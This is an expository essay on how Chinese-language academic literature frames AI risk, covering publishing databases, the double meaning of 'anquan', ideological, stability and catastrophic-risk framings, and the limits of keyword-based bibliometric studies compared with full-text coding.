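# How Chinese-Language Scholarship Frames AI Risk: The Bibliometric Evidence

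## Chinese academic publishing and the vocabulary of AI risk

Chinese universities and think tanks have published thousands of articles and reports in Chinese on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), few of which exist in English. Some authors worry about chatbots that contradict the Communist Party, others about layoffs and online fraud, and others about machines that people can no longer control. Their views matter partly because the Chinese government listens to academics. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) argues that senior Chinese scholars often carry more weight in policy debates than their American counterparts, since they fill advisory committees while business leaders mostly stay out of public argument. That influence belongs to a few eminent people and does not extend to the average journal article.

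Understanding how this literature treats AI means finding out who writes it (in which disciplines and with whose money), what the authors fear, and what changed, especially after 2023. No single study sorts the articles by discipline, funder and danger at once, so the answers have to come from partial evidence. Much of it is bibliometric, which means that researchers count publications and analyse their keywords, authors, citations and funding notes. To interpret these counts, a reader first needs to know where Chinese scholars publish and what their words for risk mean.

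### Where Chinese scholars publish, and why

China's domestic journal system is very large. According to official figures cited in *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), Chinese-language natural science journals published about 997,300 articles in 2023, while Chinese researchers published about 728,700 in journals covered by the Science Citation Index, an international index of mostly English-language titles.

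Most studies of the Chinese-language literature start from CNKI (China National Knowledge Infrastructure), a commercial database that began at Tsinghua University and has the largest full-text collection of Chinese journals. It also holds dissertations, conference papers and newspapers, and *WeChat uptake of Chinese scholarly journals* (2022) notes that its holdings include non-academic periodicals and go back to 1915. A CNKI search can therefore return an article from a leading law review next to one from a trade magazine, so the total shows how much was published but not how well regarded the sources are. Researchers abroad also have trouble checking such totals, because CNKI announced in March 2023 that it would end access for universities outside mainland China, although some foreign libraries still have access.

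To narrow the results, researchers usually keep only articles in "core journals", which are those on one of several official or semi-official lists. Zhang and colleagues count seven prominent lists, two of which come up constantly. The Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index (CSSCI), compiled by Nanjing University, covers only the social sciences and humanities. Its 2019–2020 edition had 568 core journals and another 214 in an expanded tier. Peking University Library's guide to core journals, first published in 1992, covers every discipline. Its 2023 edition lists 1,987 titles, including 446 in industrial technology and 66 in politics and law. A study that keeps only CSSCI journals will include few computer scientists because their journals are not on the list, so its results are not evidence that Chinese computer scientists have no interest in AI risk.

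Scholars write for these journals because their careers depend on it. Caixin Global's *The Dark World of Chinese Academic Publishing* (2018) reported that China had an estimated 362,000 doctoral students and more than 5,000 journals, and that most universities required those students to publish in one of the 554 journals then on the CSSCI list. The state now also rewards domestic publication in the social sciences and expects that work to draw on Marxist theory. Choosing which danger to write about is therefore also a career decision. An article on ideological security may reflect real worry, a good sense of what editors will accept, or both, and keyword counts cannot distinguish between these motives.

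International databases are a poor substitute for CNKI. Zhang and colleagues checked OpenAlex, a free index that bibliometric researchers increasingly use, against the Peking University list. OpenAlex covered 37% of the journals overall but only 10 of the 66 in politics and law, and it held about 9,300 of the roughly 47,800 articles in those ten. It also labelled most of the Chinese-language articles as English. More than 94% of the records came from an older database that closed in 2021, and coverage of recent years is thin. A search of OpenAlex for Chinese-language work on AI risk would therefore miss most of what scholars wrote after ChatGPT's release.

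### Chinese-language articles and English-language papers

Researchers in China also publish heavily in English, and that work looks different from their Chinese-language work. Sheehan describes a growing number of technical papers from leading Chinese universities on how to make advanced AI systems behave as intended, and many of these papers build on Western safety research. In 2025 the newsletter AI Safety in China reported on papers about the risk of AI agents copying themselves and about defences against malicious retraining of models. In 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, and the policy scholar Xue Lan joined Western researchers in an English-language paper that warned of human extinction.

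The domestic social science literature gives a different impression. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), by the German China think tank MERICS, reviewed Chinese academic work since 2017 on the social and ethical effects of AI. It found that most of this work set out concepts and proposed norms or regulations, with little critical research on particular applications. Someone who read only the English papers could easily conclude that China shares the international concern about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, while someone who read only the Chinese journals could conclude that it hardly does. Both would be generalising about Chinese opinion from a sample limited by language and discipline.

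Publishing incentives widen the gap. Times Higher Education's *Research relevant to China ‘cast aside in race for citations’* (2020) reports a warning by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that social scientists under pressure to publish abroad choose subjects that Western journals are likely to approve. English-language papers by Chinese authors are thus a filtered sample, much as the domestic articles are. But the division is not strict, since one of the earliest prominent Chinese warnings about catastrophic AI, by Gao Wen and co-authors, appeared in a Chinese engineering journal in 2021.

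### Anquan: one word for safety and security

Gao's article also illustrates the main difficulty of vocabulary. "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", as it is titled in English, is about an AI system that improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities. English-speaking researchers would classify this problem as "AI safety", whereas "security" suggests hackers or hostile states. The Chinese word behind the title, *anquan* (安全), covers both safety, meaning freedom from accidents or from a system's own harmful behaviour, and security, meaning protection from attackers or from threats to the state. Context often shows which one an author means, but in writing about AI it frequently does not, so the translator has to choose.

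English-language sources use both "safety" and "security" in naming a technical standard for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translates the title as "Basic Safety Requirements", while Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, call the draft "Basic Security Requirements". *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of government-linked bodies that do work like that of the British and American AI safety institutes, uses "safety/security" for the national standard that grew out of it. Readers would expect tests for dangerous behaviour from the first title and tests for break-ins from the second, but the committee's tests dealt with bias, privacy violations and politically unwelcome content.

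A third example is the official slogan that AI must be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of China's national AI plan translates *anquan* as "safe" in one place ("safe, reliable, and controllable development") and as "secure" in another ("secure and controllable" applications). "Safe" makes the slogan sound like an engineering goal, but Sheehan thinks party leaders mostly used the slogan to mean national security and China's own control over the technology.

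Translators' habits have changed too, which can look like a change in Chinese thinking. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a paper from CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, used "security" in the title "AI Security White Paper". ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* translated the same Chinese term in a 2025 CAICT report as "safety/security".

Observers disagree about whether Chinese officials now mean something new by *anquan*. Sheehan, interviewed by Colville (2024) in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, said that the party's talk of *anquan* in AI used to be mostly about ideology, political stability and online content, but had begun to include catastrophic risk. His main evidence is a party decision of July 2024 that called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. The call appeared in a passage on public safety, near food and drug safety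 and biosecurity, while the decision dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese political language, replied in 2025 that outsiders were imagining a convergence. It pointed to a new Chinese standard that lists 31 "main safety and security risks", starting with violations of "core socialist values", the party's official list of approved values. The two sides are reading different documents, and each may be right about its own. This is a problem for bibliometrics, because a rise in articles with *anquan* among their keywords would fit either account.

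### Three framings of the danger

A risk framing is an author's choice of what counts as the danger, who is threatened and who should act. Three framings matter most in this literature, and each has its own typical sentences.

Ideological security is the protection of the party's official values and its leadership over public opinion. Here the danger is what an AI system writes or recommends, and the remedy is for regulators and companies to control it. In a typical sentence, China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires services to uphold core socialist values and avoid content "inciting subversion of national sovereignty or the overturn of the socialist system" (English version from the AGORA policy database).

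Social stability means the absence of disorder, including disorder caused by job loss, rumours, fraud or public anger. The State Council, China's cabinet, wrote in the 2017 plan that AI would have "far-reaching effects on the management of government, economic security, and social stability", just after mentioning changes in employment and violations of privacy. But the same plan also said AI had an "irreplaceable role in effectively maintaining social stability". An article with "social stability" among its keywords may therefore treat AI as a threat to stability or as a way to maintain it, and readers can only tell which from the text. MERICS reads the related phrase "societal security" as putting collective wellbeing, as the party defines it, ahead of individual freedom.

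Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Authors who use this framing discuss loss of control, or the use of AI to make biological and other weapons, as threats to humanity in general. In a typical sentence, Gao and his co-authors write that if a system improves itself without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

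The framings overlap in practice. The 2023 rules list harm to "national unity and social stability" alongside subversion, combining concerns about order and ideology. In 2025, according to AI Safety in China, an international relations scholar at Tongji University argued that China should classify existential risk from AI as a national security issue, which applies the language of state security to a danger that faces everyone. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes an official framework from September 2025 that covers political content, job losses and loss of human control, and whose official English uses "safety" for *anquan* throughout. Anyone sorting articles by framing has to go by the harm the author describes, since the keyword alone will often mislead.

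### Dates that serve as turning points

To find out what changed, researchers compare articles from before and after some event. Five dates come up most often:

- July 2017: The State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set goals up to 2030 and also called for laws, ethical norms and ways to assess AI *anquan*.
- November 2022: The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. Singer and Sheehan argue that it convinced Chinese leaders that their country had fallen behind, and Sheehan adds that Chinese debate on AI safety picked up quickly in the months that followed.
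- July 2023: The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the rules on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August.
- October 2023: President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. In the English text, China’s Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the government urged all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security", where "security" is again *anquan*. It also said that AI must always remain under human control.
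- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which performed on a level with the best American systems of the time and, in Singer and Sheehan's account, restored the leadership's confidence.

Three of the five fall within eleven months of each other, and journal articles often appear long after their authors finish them. A count by calendar year can show that the literature grew or changed direction after 2023, but it can hardly separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the new rules or Xi's initiative.

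Scholars also helped shape the rules. Singer and Sheehan report that after the regulator published a strict draft in April 2023, Chinese academics held roundtables and wrote articles arguing for looser terms, and the final version adopted many of their suggestions. A study that treats the rules as the cause of that year's articles would therefore reverse cause and effect for some of them.

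## Publication counts and keyword maps

Researchers studying how Chinese writing on AI risk has changed usually begin by counting articles and mapping their keywords. The standard tool is CiteSpace, a free program by Chaomei Chen of Drexel University, which takes records from a database such as CNKI and draws a network of the keywords that appear together. Some newer studies use topic models, which sort texts by their wording. Both methods can cover thousands of articles, more than anyone has time to read, but the results depend heavily on choices the researcher makes before running the program.

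### How a keyword map is made

These studies begin with a database search. For *Research Hotspots and Trends of Educational Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) searched CNKI for the topics "artificial intelligence", "education" and "ethics". The search returned 314 records in June 2021. The researchers removed 109 by hand, leaving 205 that included journal articles, dissertations and conference papers. Many researchers filter by journal instead. For *人工智能治理研究的发展态势与展望* ("Trends and Prospects of AI Governance Research"), Lai (2022) kept only articles in journals on the Peking University or CSSCI core lists.

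CiteSpace then counts the keywords that authors attach to their articles. In Luo and colleagues' sample, "artificial intelligence" appeared 119 times, while "ethics", the second most common keyword, appeared only 11 times. A keyword needed only four appearances to rank in the top 22.

Next the program counts pairs. Suppose that "ethics" appears in 5 papers, "education" in 4, and both together in 3. The raw count of 3 means little by itself, because two very common keywords will often meet by chance. CiteSpace therefore usually divides it by the square root of the product of the two totals, which gives a measure called cosine similarity:

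3 / √(5 × 4) ≈ 0.67

The result is 0 if two keywords never appear together and 1 if they always do. The correction makes a large difference for common keywords. If "artificial intelligence" appears in 100 papers, including all 5 papers with the keyword "ethics", the similarity is only 5 / √(100 × 5), or about 0.22.

The program then sorts the keywords into clusters that are more strongly linked internally than to the rest of the network, and labels each cluster with a typical term. Researchers usually report two quality scores. Modularity (Q) measures how cleanly the network divides into clusters, and silhouette (S) measures how much better each keyword fits its own cluster than any other. By convention, a Q above 0.3 and an S above 0.7 are good.

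Luo and colleagues reported scores of 0.72 and 0.92, but two of their eleven clusters have the same label, "practice path". They also date all 205 articles to the preceding five years, but their keyword table lists "intelligent age" as first appearing in 2000. High scores mean that the network divides neatly, but the data can still contain errors.

Finally, CiteSpace detects "burst" words, whose frequency jumps well above its usual level for a year or more. A fairly rare word can therefore burst while a very common one does not.

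Topic models work from the text itself, so they do not need keywords. *基于BERTopic的生成式人工智能主题图谱与演化分析* ("A BERTopic-Based Topic Map of Generative AI and Its Evolution", 2025), published in a Chinese information science journal, uses a topic model called BERTopic. BERTopic uses a language model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then shortens these lists and treats each dense group of texts as a topic. The researchers name each topic based on its typical words.

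BERTopic is useful for studying risk because it can group articles that describe the same danger in different words, whereas CiteSpace would count their keywords separately. But BERTopic normally assigns each article a single topic, so an article on the risks of chatbots in schools will count towards either education or risk.

### The literature before ChatGPT

Lai's study is the best baseline because its data stop at the end of 2021. Lai, who teaches public administration at the Central Party School in Beijing, searched CNKI for "artificial intelligence" paired in turn with "governance", "government", "policy", "law" and "public", and found 2,824 articles in core journals. The equivalent English search in Web of Science, an international index of mostly English-language journals, returned 3,549.

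The number of Chinese-language articles rose sharply in 2018 but levelled off after 2020, with 692 in 2021, while the number in English kept rising and reached 1,329 that year. Lai suggests two reasons: some Chinese scholars had begun to publish in English instead, and domestic research had not kept up with practice. If the first is right, interest among Chinese scholars can grow even when the number of Chinese-language articles stays flat.

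Few of these articles had keywords about danger. After "artificial intelligence" (909 appearances), "robots" (196) and "big data" (132), the most common terms included "social governance" (40), "government governance" (36) and "data governance" (32). "Risk governance" ranked nineteenth, with 22 appearances in 2,824 articles, or less than 1%. The top 20 had no word for ideology, loss of control or alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). "Ethics", "privacy" and "employment" were also missing, so the gap was not limited to the most political or extreme dangers.

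This is partly because "AI governance" has two meanings in this literature. Lai distinguishes officials' use of AI to govern society from the governance of AI itself, and counts both. Terms such as "social governance" and "government governance" mostly refer to the first.

The search also returned many engineering articles. "Path planning", a problem in robotics, appeared 32 times, "image processing" formed its own cluster, and an agricultural engineering journal was among the five with the most articles. One likely cause is the search term for "law", the single character 法, which is also part of the Chinese words for "method" and "algorithm". If so, the share of risk keywords among governance articles is somewhat higher than Lai's figures imply.

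Lai's burst words are more informative about timing. The new ones in 2021 were "policy instruments", "government services" and "risk", so interest in risk was already growing a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A study with data starting in 2023 could easily make this growth look like a reaction to the chatbot.

### Growth and themes after ChatGPT

Only one of the later studies covers all AI research in leading social science journals both before and after ChatGPT's release. Zhu and Chu (2024), in *中国人工智能研究热点与趋势* ("Research Hotspots and Trends of AI in China"), analysed CSSCI articles from 2017 to 2023. According to the abstract, research began to grow in 2017 and boomed in 2018. That timing fits the State Council's plan of July 2017 much better than it fits ChatGPT's release.

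The main subjects were AI ethics, changes in management, education policy and legal regulation. Zhu and Chu expected more work on the digital economy, ethical dilemmas, the status of intelligent machines and the labour market. The journal received their manuscript on 31 October 2023, so unless they added data during revision, their data for 2023 are incomplete and would include few articles written in response to the July 2023 rules on generative AI.

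Bibliometric studies of generative AI research find more attention to risk. *基于CiteSpace的国内生成式人工智能研究可视化分析* (2025) ("A CiteSpace Visual Analysis of Chinese Research on Generative AI") divides the literature into basic technical research, research on applications, and risk governance. The leading terms in its abstract are large models, human-machine collaboration, higher education, data security and agile governance (rules that regulators adjust quickly as the technology changes). *Anquan* appears, but as part of "data security", which usually concerns leaks and misuse of data.

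The BERTopic study offers the clearest sign of change over time. It identified 20 topics, including educational technology, content services, and "risk and technology governance". Education was long central to the research, while the risk topic rose steadily. Over the same years, research moved from exploring the technology towards particular applications. The abstract gives no yearly figures for these changes. It also does not name the database, so the topics may come partly from English-language papers.

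Such studies often use "risk" in a modest sense. *生成式人工智能在国内高等教育中的应用现状与发展路向* ("Generative AI in Chinese Higher Education"; Zhang and Chen, 2025) lists risk governance among the main topics and describes a turn from applications towards ethical reflection. But its recommendations concern closer collaboration, empirical research, the purpose of education, digital literacy and ethical limits. The paper discusses how universities should handle a new tool and has little to do with political order or human survival.

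Research on AI ethics gives a similar impression. Han's *人工智能伦理的研究现状、前沿演进与治理对策* ("AI Ethics: State of Research, Emerging Questions and Governance", 2024) presents AI's uncertainty as a source of moral problems and a challenge to the rule of law. Wang and Ni's *人工智能伦理的研究趋势、挑战与治理* ("AI Ethics: Research Trends, Challenges and Governance", 2024) reviews five years of writing on the subject and calls on technology companies to deal with bias and privacy.

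Li and Shou (2024), in *基于CiteSpace的人工智能伦理风险研究进展* ("Progress in Research on AI Ethical Risk: A CiteSpace Study"), compared CNKI with Web of Science. In both databases, research on ethical risk grew slowly at first, then quickly. The Chinese work focused on ethics in education, ethical risk and ethical governance, while the international work focused on medical ethics, mental health and uses of the technology. Over time, Chinese authors turned from technical development to ethical norms, especially human-machine coexistence and "value consensus". International authors moved from ethical frameworks towards improving algorithms, managing risk, and the use of generative AI by individuals and families.

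The Chinese and English versions of the abstract differ on one point. In the Chinese version, the number of Chinese publications is still catching up with the international level, while in the English version it is "aligning" with that level. Readers of the English version could overestimate China's output.

*A Bibliometric Comparison of Chinese and International Research* (2024) is more critical of the Chinese work. It also used CNKI and Web of Science but searched for generative AI, and it lists "moral efficacy" and foundational knowledge among four areas where Chinese research should improve. This does not necessarily contradict Li and Shou, because a search for ethical risk finds papers about ethics, whereas a search for generative AI also finds many papers that don't discuss ethics.

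Public administration seems to have changed less. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Governance*, mapped about ten years of Chinese and foreign articles in core journals. They found the same two strands that Lai had described in 2022: AI as a tool of government and AI as something to be governed. They also found considerable agreement between Chinese and foreign authors about potential risks and ethics. The abstract does not show whether either strand grew relative to the other after 2022.

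Gao (2025), in *基于CiteSpace的人工智能背景下劳动力就业研究可视化分析* ("A CiteSpace Analysis of Research on Employment and AI"), finds that research on AI and jobs, which bears on social stability, began growing rapidly in 2016. According to Gao, the research focused on technology from 2018 to 2021, on effects in 2021 and 2022, and on differences between applications from 2022 to 2024. The most prominent keywords in both Chinese and English articles were "artificial intelligence", "robots" and "employment". These keywords cannot show whether Chinese economists write about layoffs as a threat to public order or only as an economic question.

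*数智赋能的生成式人工智能(GenAI)安全治理研究现状计量分析* (Chen and Chen, 2026) is a quantitative analysis devoted to research on governing the *anquan* of generative AI. The journal's English title translates *anquan* as "security", which does not show which dangers the analysis covered.

The samples behind the main findings differ a good deal. In this comparison, a dash marks a detail that the study's abstract leaves out.

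| Study | Source of articles | Subject | Years | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Chu | CSSCI journals | AI | 2017–2023 | – |
| *基于CiteSpace的国内生成式人工智能研究可视化分析* | CNKI, core journals | Generative AI | – | 486 |
| Zhang and Chen | CNKI | Generative AI in higher education | – | 344 |
| Han | CNKI | AI ethics | 2014–2024 | 1,365 |
| Li and Shou | CNKI and Web of Science | AI ethical risk | 2014–2024 | – |
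| Jiang and Xie | Chinese and foreign core journals | AI and public governance | About ten years | – |
| Gao | CNKI and Web of Science | AI and employment | To 2024 | – |

These differences make it hard to measure the change after 2023. Lai searched for AI and governance, while several later researchers searched for generative AI. If "risk governance" is more prominent in the later results, the literature may have changed, or the new search terms may have found a different part of it. Few authors used the term "generative AI" until late 2022, so searches for it find almost no earlier papers to compare, and publication counts were bound to rise from close to zero.

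The studies that cover the periods both before and after ChatGPT's release avoid this problem, but their abstracts do not give the share of articles that dealt with risk in each year. The evidence therefore supports the claim that attention to risk and ethics rose, but it does not show by how much, or how much of the rise would have happened without ChatGPT's release.

### Ideology, loss of control and alignment in the results

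None of the leading terms reported in the general studies of AI governance, ethics or generative AI refers to ideological security, loss of control or alignment. The closest to ideology is "ideological and political education", which appeared four times in the paper by Luo and colleagues, where a cluster was also named after a related phrase. The subject is compulsory in Chinese schools and universities, so the keyword refers to teaching and is not by itself evidence of fear about what AI might do to official values.

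Chinese scholars do pay attention to ideology. *新时代十年我国意识形态安全的研究动向* ("Trends in Chinese Research on Ideological Security in the New Era") maps 2,148 CSSCI articles on ideological security published since 2012. That is nearly as many as Lai found on all of AI governance, although many of the ideological security articles have nothing to do with AI.

*人工智能时代思想政治教育研究进展* ("Research on Ideological and Political Education in the Age of AI") draws on a CNKI search for "artificial intelligence" together with "ideological and political education". It reports a first phase of research in 2016 and 2017, rapid growth in the next two years and a surge from 2020, and identifies generative AI as the likely next major topic. Hong and Zhai (2024) mapped related research on ideology and the internet in *国内网络意识形态研究的学术图景、热点演进及未来展望* ("Chinese Research on Online Ideology"). Searching only for "AI ethics" can miss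 much of this writing, while every article found by searching for "ideological security" will concern ideology.

The same is true of catastrophic risk. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) searched for statements by Chinese leaders and experts, starting with the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (通用人工智能), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. It drew further search terms from the results, such as "existential risk" (生存风险) and "alignment" (对齐). None of the queries that Lai or Luo and colleagues describe contains any of these terms, so an article on existential risk could enter their samples only if it also mentioned governance, law, education or another of their search terms.

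Loss of control is at a further disadvantage because its vocabulary is unsettled. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, notes that Chinese-language literature has no established definition of the term as applied to AI. Authors with much the same concern may write about loss of control, superintelligence, existential risk or controllability.

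Many mapping studies then leave out keywords that fall below a minimum frequency. If the minimum is five and sixteen articles are divided evenly among four such terms, each term appears in only four articles and none is mapped. A topic model could in principle bring these articles together if there were enough of them to form a dense group.

An international study shows how much the choice of search terms matters. In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) searched Scopus, another large international index, for "AI safety" or "safe AI" and analysed 608 publications. They included only keywords that appeared at least five times, and long-term risk was still among the main clusters, alongside technical subjects such as reinforcement learning and resistance to adversarial attacks.

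People who use the phrase "AI safety" are much more likely to have long-term risk in mind than people who write about AI governance in general, so the contrast with the Chinese maps is not proof that international researchers care about the long term and Chinese researchers do not. A direct Chinese equivalent of the search is hard to construct because *anquan* also means security.

There is some evidence that existential risk turns up when researchers search specifically for work on risk. Du and Yuan (2022) used CiteSpace in *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Risks in Social Science Research* and found that scholars discussed technical, ethical, social and existential risks. Du and Yuan worked at universities in Guangdong, but their abstract does not name the database they used. The discussion of existential risk may have come from English-language papers, in which case it would not be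 evidence about Chinese journals.

Alignment is also difficult to trace because similar terms, and even the standard Chinese term, can refer to something else. The "value consensus" that Li and Shou report sounds like alignment, but their abstract groups it with ethical norms and human-machine coexistence, and it need not involve any technical method for controlling a system. *关于人工智能全球治理的分析* ("An Analysis of the Global Governance of AI"; Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses "value alignment" for something countries should achieve through a global framework that would balance innovation-friendly regulation with cross-border cooperation. A keyword count would not distinguish this usage from research on making a model follow its designers' intentions.

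### What keywords leave out

Ge and colleagues' article is written in Chinese and appeared in the journal of the National Natural Science Foundation of China, but it maps 920 English-language papers from Web of Science. Ge and colleagues sorted this research into three themes: ethics, law and policy, and technical challenges. None of them is about ideology or loss of control.

Yet the article mentions both dangers. Its introduction refers to a Chinese white paper that lists online ideological security among the new risks of generative AI. Later, the authors call for continued work on preventing loss of control over superintelligence while protecting national sovereignty. The article's four keywords are "artificial intelligence", "global governance", "frontier trends" and "Chinese governance practice". If another researcher included it in a CiteSpace study, it would count as an article about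 global governance, and the results would not show that it mentions either danger.

This one article shows that a term can be missing from a map even when the authors discuss the subject, but it cannot show how common such omissions are. They are especially likely when a danger gets only a sentence or two in an article about something else.

The opposite error is also possible, because authors sometimes raise a danger to dismiss it. Lai lists the belief that AI will replace human workers among the misunderstandings that hold back the use of AI in governance. A scholar who makes this argument at length might well choose "employment" as a keyword, and CiteSpace would treat the article the same way as a warning about mass layoffs. Similarly, "risk governance" may refer to a grave threat or a routine matter that existing rules can handle.

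Bibliometric researchers know about this limit. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) notes that bibliometrics "does not offer insights into the thematic content of the articles", so it also analyses the content of the most-cited works.

### Comparing growth with a baseline

The number of articles on AI of every kind has grown, so a rise in the number on AI risk does not mean that risk has become more important to scholars. Suppose a database has 100 articles on AI risk out of 2,000 on AI in one year, and 300 out of 8,000 a few years later. The number of risk articles has tripled, but their share has fallen from 5% to 3.75%. Most of the studies above report only the number of risk articles, not their share.

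The baseline for China would have to come from Chinese-language journals. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) reports 10,733 results for "machine learning" in CNKI, against 4,365 papers with Chinese affiliations in Scopus. Comparing Chinese-language articles on risk with Chinese authors' English-language output on AI would therefore leave out a large part of the country's AI research.

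The English-language literature on AI ethics also grew quickly. *Ethical and social dynamics in artificial intelligence and society* (2026) reports that publications in Web of Science and Scopus increased by more than 100%, particularly between 2023 and 2024. Li and Shou likewise found slow and then rapid growth both in China and abroad. Chinese rules or Xi Jinping's initiative may have encouraged some of the Chinese articles, but rapid growth alone is not evidence that they did, because the literature also grew rapidly abroad.

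Even the English-language figures vary with the search. Ge and colleagues found 920 papers on AI governance, including 122 from 2021, 183 from 2022, 241 from 2023 and 253 from 2024. They call the growth since 2020 explosive, but the annual increase fell from 50% in 2022 to 32% in 2023 and 5% in 2024. Indexing delays may have lowered the 2024 count, though the release of ChatGPT did not produce an obvious jump in 2023 either.

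Publications on "AI safety", by contrast, more than quadrupled in two years, from about 45 in 2022 to 86 in 2023 and 198 in 2024, as calculated from the percentages that Azmi and colleagues report. Growth after ChatGPT therefore appears to slow in the governance search but speed up in the safety search. These two related English-language searches differ so much that it would be unwise to read much into the growth rate from any single Chinese-language search.

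*Rise of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Science*, a study from another field, uses a better design. It compares the growth of publications on generative AI from 2017 to 2023 with that of other AI publications. Its data come from OpenAlex, whose coverage of recent Chinese journals is too thin for the present question, but a researcher could make the same comparison in CNKI. They could count all core-journal articles on AI for each year, and then count those that also mention ideological security, unemployment, loss of control or another danger. The shares would show which concerns had become more common since 2023, although the researcher would still have to read the articles to learn what their authors thought of those concerns.

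## Studies that read the full articles

Learning what authors think of a danger requires reading their articles. For *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, Zhu (2022) read 262 Chinese articles on AI ethics and coded them by hand. For *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics*, a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, Jiang (2025) used a language model to classify 844 Chinese-language articles and 598 English-language articles by researchers in the European Union.

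Jiang first tried two methods that took less work, one using keyword lists and the other using abstracts, but neither matched the results of hand coding. The keyword method depended too heavily on which words were listed, and abstracts often left out much of what the paper discussed. The trials were small, but they are a direct reason to treat keyword maps with caution.

### The concerns in 262 articles

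Zhu, who works at the University of Turku in Finland, searched CNKI for 人工智能伦理 ("AI ethics") and kept only articles published in CSSCI journals between 2011 and 2020. The search returned 328 articles. Zhu removed 55 after checking their titles, abstracts and keywords, and another 11 while reading the rest in full.

Although the sample's date range covers the decade, 289 of the 328 articles appeared in 2020, 36 in 2019 and only 3 earlier. Zhu probably missed many early articles, since Jiang used a broader search and kept 137 social science articles from 2015 to 2019, even after discarding about two-thirds of the social science results. Zhu's findings therefore mainly describe what scholars wrote in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

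Zhu coded the articles line by line, giving a short label to each passage about an ethical issue, a real scandal, a proposed solution or a guideline that the authors cited. Zhu also coded each author's gender and institution. The labels at first kept the authors' own wording, and Zhu grouped them afterwards. This produced 2,847 codes, 745 of them for ethical issues.

| Issue | Count | Typical subjects |
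|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 | Intrusion into private life, surveillance |
| Equality | 95 | Price discrimination, unequal access to AI, monopolies |
| Human agency | 88 | AI as a moral agent, AI that surpasses people |
| Responsibility | 58 | Blame for accidents and automated fake news |
| Security | 50 | Malfunctions, war, hostile propaganda |
| Freedom | 49 | Narrowing of information and choice |
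| Autonomy | 42 | Overdependence on AI |
| Unemployment | 41 | Job losses |
| Legality | 39 | The status of AI in criminal and intellectual property law |
| Transparency | 37 | Algorithms that nobody can explain |

No issue dominated, and even privacy came up in at most 38% of the articles. The most common complaint under equality was that online shops use algorithms to charge customers different prices for the same product. Authors mentioned racist, sexist or ageist AI only briefly and wrote more about the digital divide and the power of large technology companies.

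The entry for freedom shows the advantage of reading over searching. A search for "freedom" (自由) would have found almost none of the relevant discussion, because very few authors used the word. They wrote instead about "information cocoons", in which people see only a narrow range of opinion, or about AI teachers and judges that push everyone towards the same behaviour. They discussed surveillance as a matter of privacy.

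Nearly half of the 50 security codes concerned national security. Some authors feared that AI would speed up an arms race or make war more likely. Others feared that terrorists or hostile foreign powers would use deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) to spread propaganda and manipulate public opinion. This second fear is close to ideological security, though the threat comes from foreign enemies rather than from what a Chinese chatbot might write. National security came up in fewer than one article in ten, but this search, like those behind the keyword maps of AI ethics, would miss much of the writing on ideological security.

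Human agency is the most surprising entry, because none of the leading terms in the keyword maps refers to anything similar. Scholars writing about it asked whether an AI system with general abilities should count as a moral agent, or what would happen if AI overtook humanity. Zhu describes a group of scholars concerned with such long-term questions, split between those who insisted that human interests must come first and those who questioned this principle, often arguing that Chinese tradition has a different view of how people and machines should relate.

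Zeng Yi, lead author of the *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), is close to the second camp. In an interview that Zhu quotes, Zeng called purely human-centred principles short-sighted and argued that people would also have to change to live alongside future AI. The category containing the 88 codes also includes the question of whether a person can marry a machine. The codes therefore show that Chinese ethicists were interested in very advanced AI well before ChatGPT, but not that they feared losing control of it.

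### Foreign scandals and domestic law

Fewer than half of the articles (120) mentioned a real case of AI causing trouble, and the companies they named were mostly foreign. They mentioned Google 41 times, Facebook 32 and Microsoft 21, compared with 8 for ByteDance, 7 for the social app company Momo and 5 for Baidu. The cases they mentioned most often were AlphaGo (Google's Go-playing program), Tay (a Microsoft chatbot that produced discriminatory remarks) and Sophia (a robot that received Saudi citizenship).

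Authors could have chosen Chinese examples. Zhu lists several, including the death of Wei Zexi, a student who had found a cancer treatment through Baidu, a headband that monitored schoolchildren's brainwaves, and China's first lawsuit over facial recognition. Authors also wrote very little about government systems, such as facial recognition for surveillance or the social credit system.

Zhu suggests that authors may have avoided domestic cases to stay out of controversy, or that journals may have rejected articles that discussed them, but does not test either explanation. AlphaGo, Tay and Sophia were famous worldwide, which may partly explain the pattern. But government surveillance was also widely known, so fame hardly explains why the articles did not discuss it. Whatever the cause, the table above ranks the concerns that scholars published, and it probably underrepresents dangers that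 involve the Chinese state.

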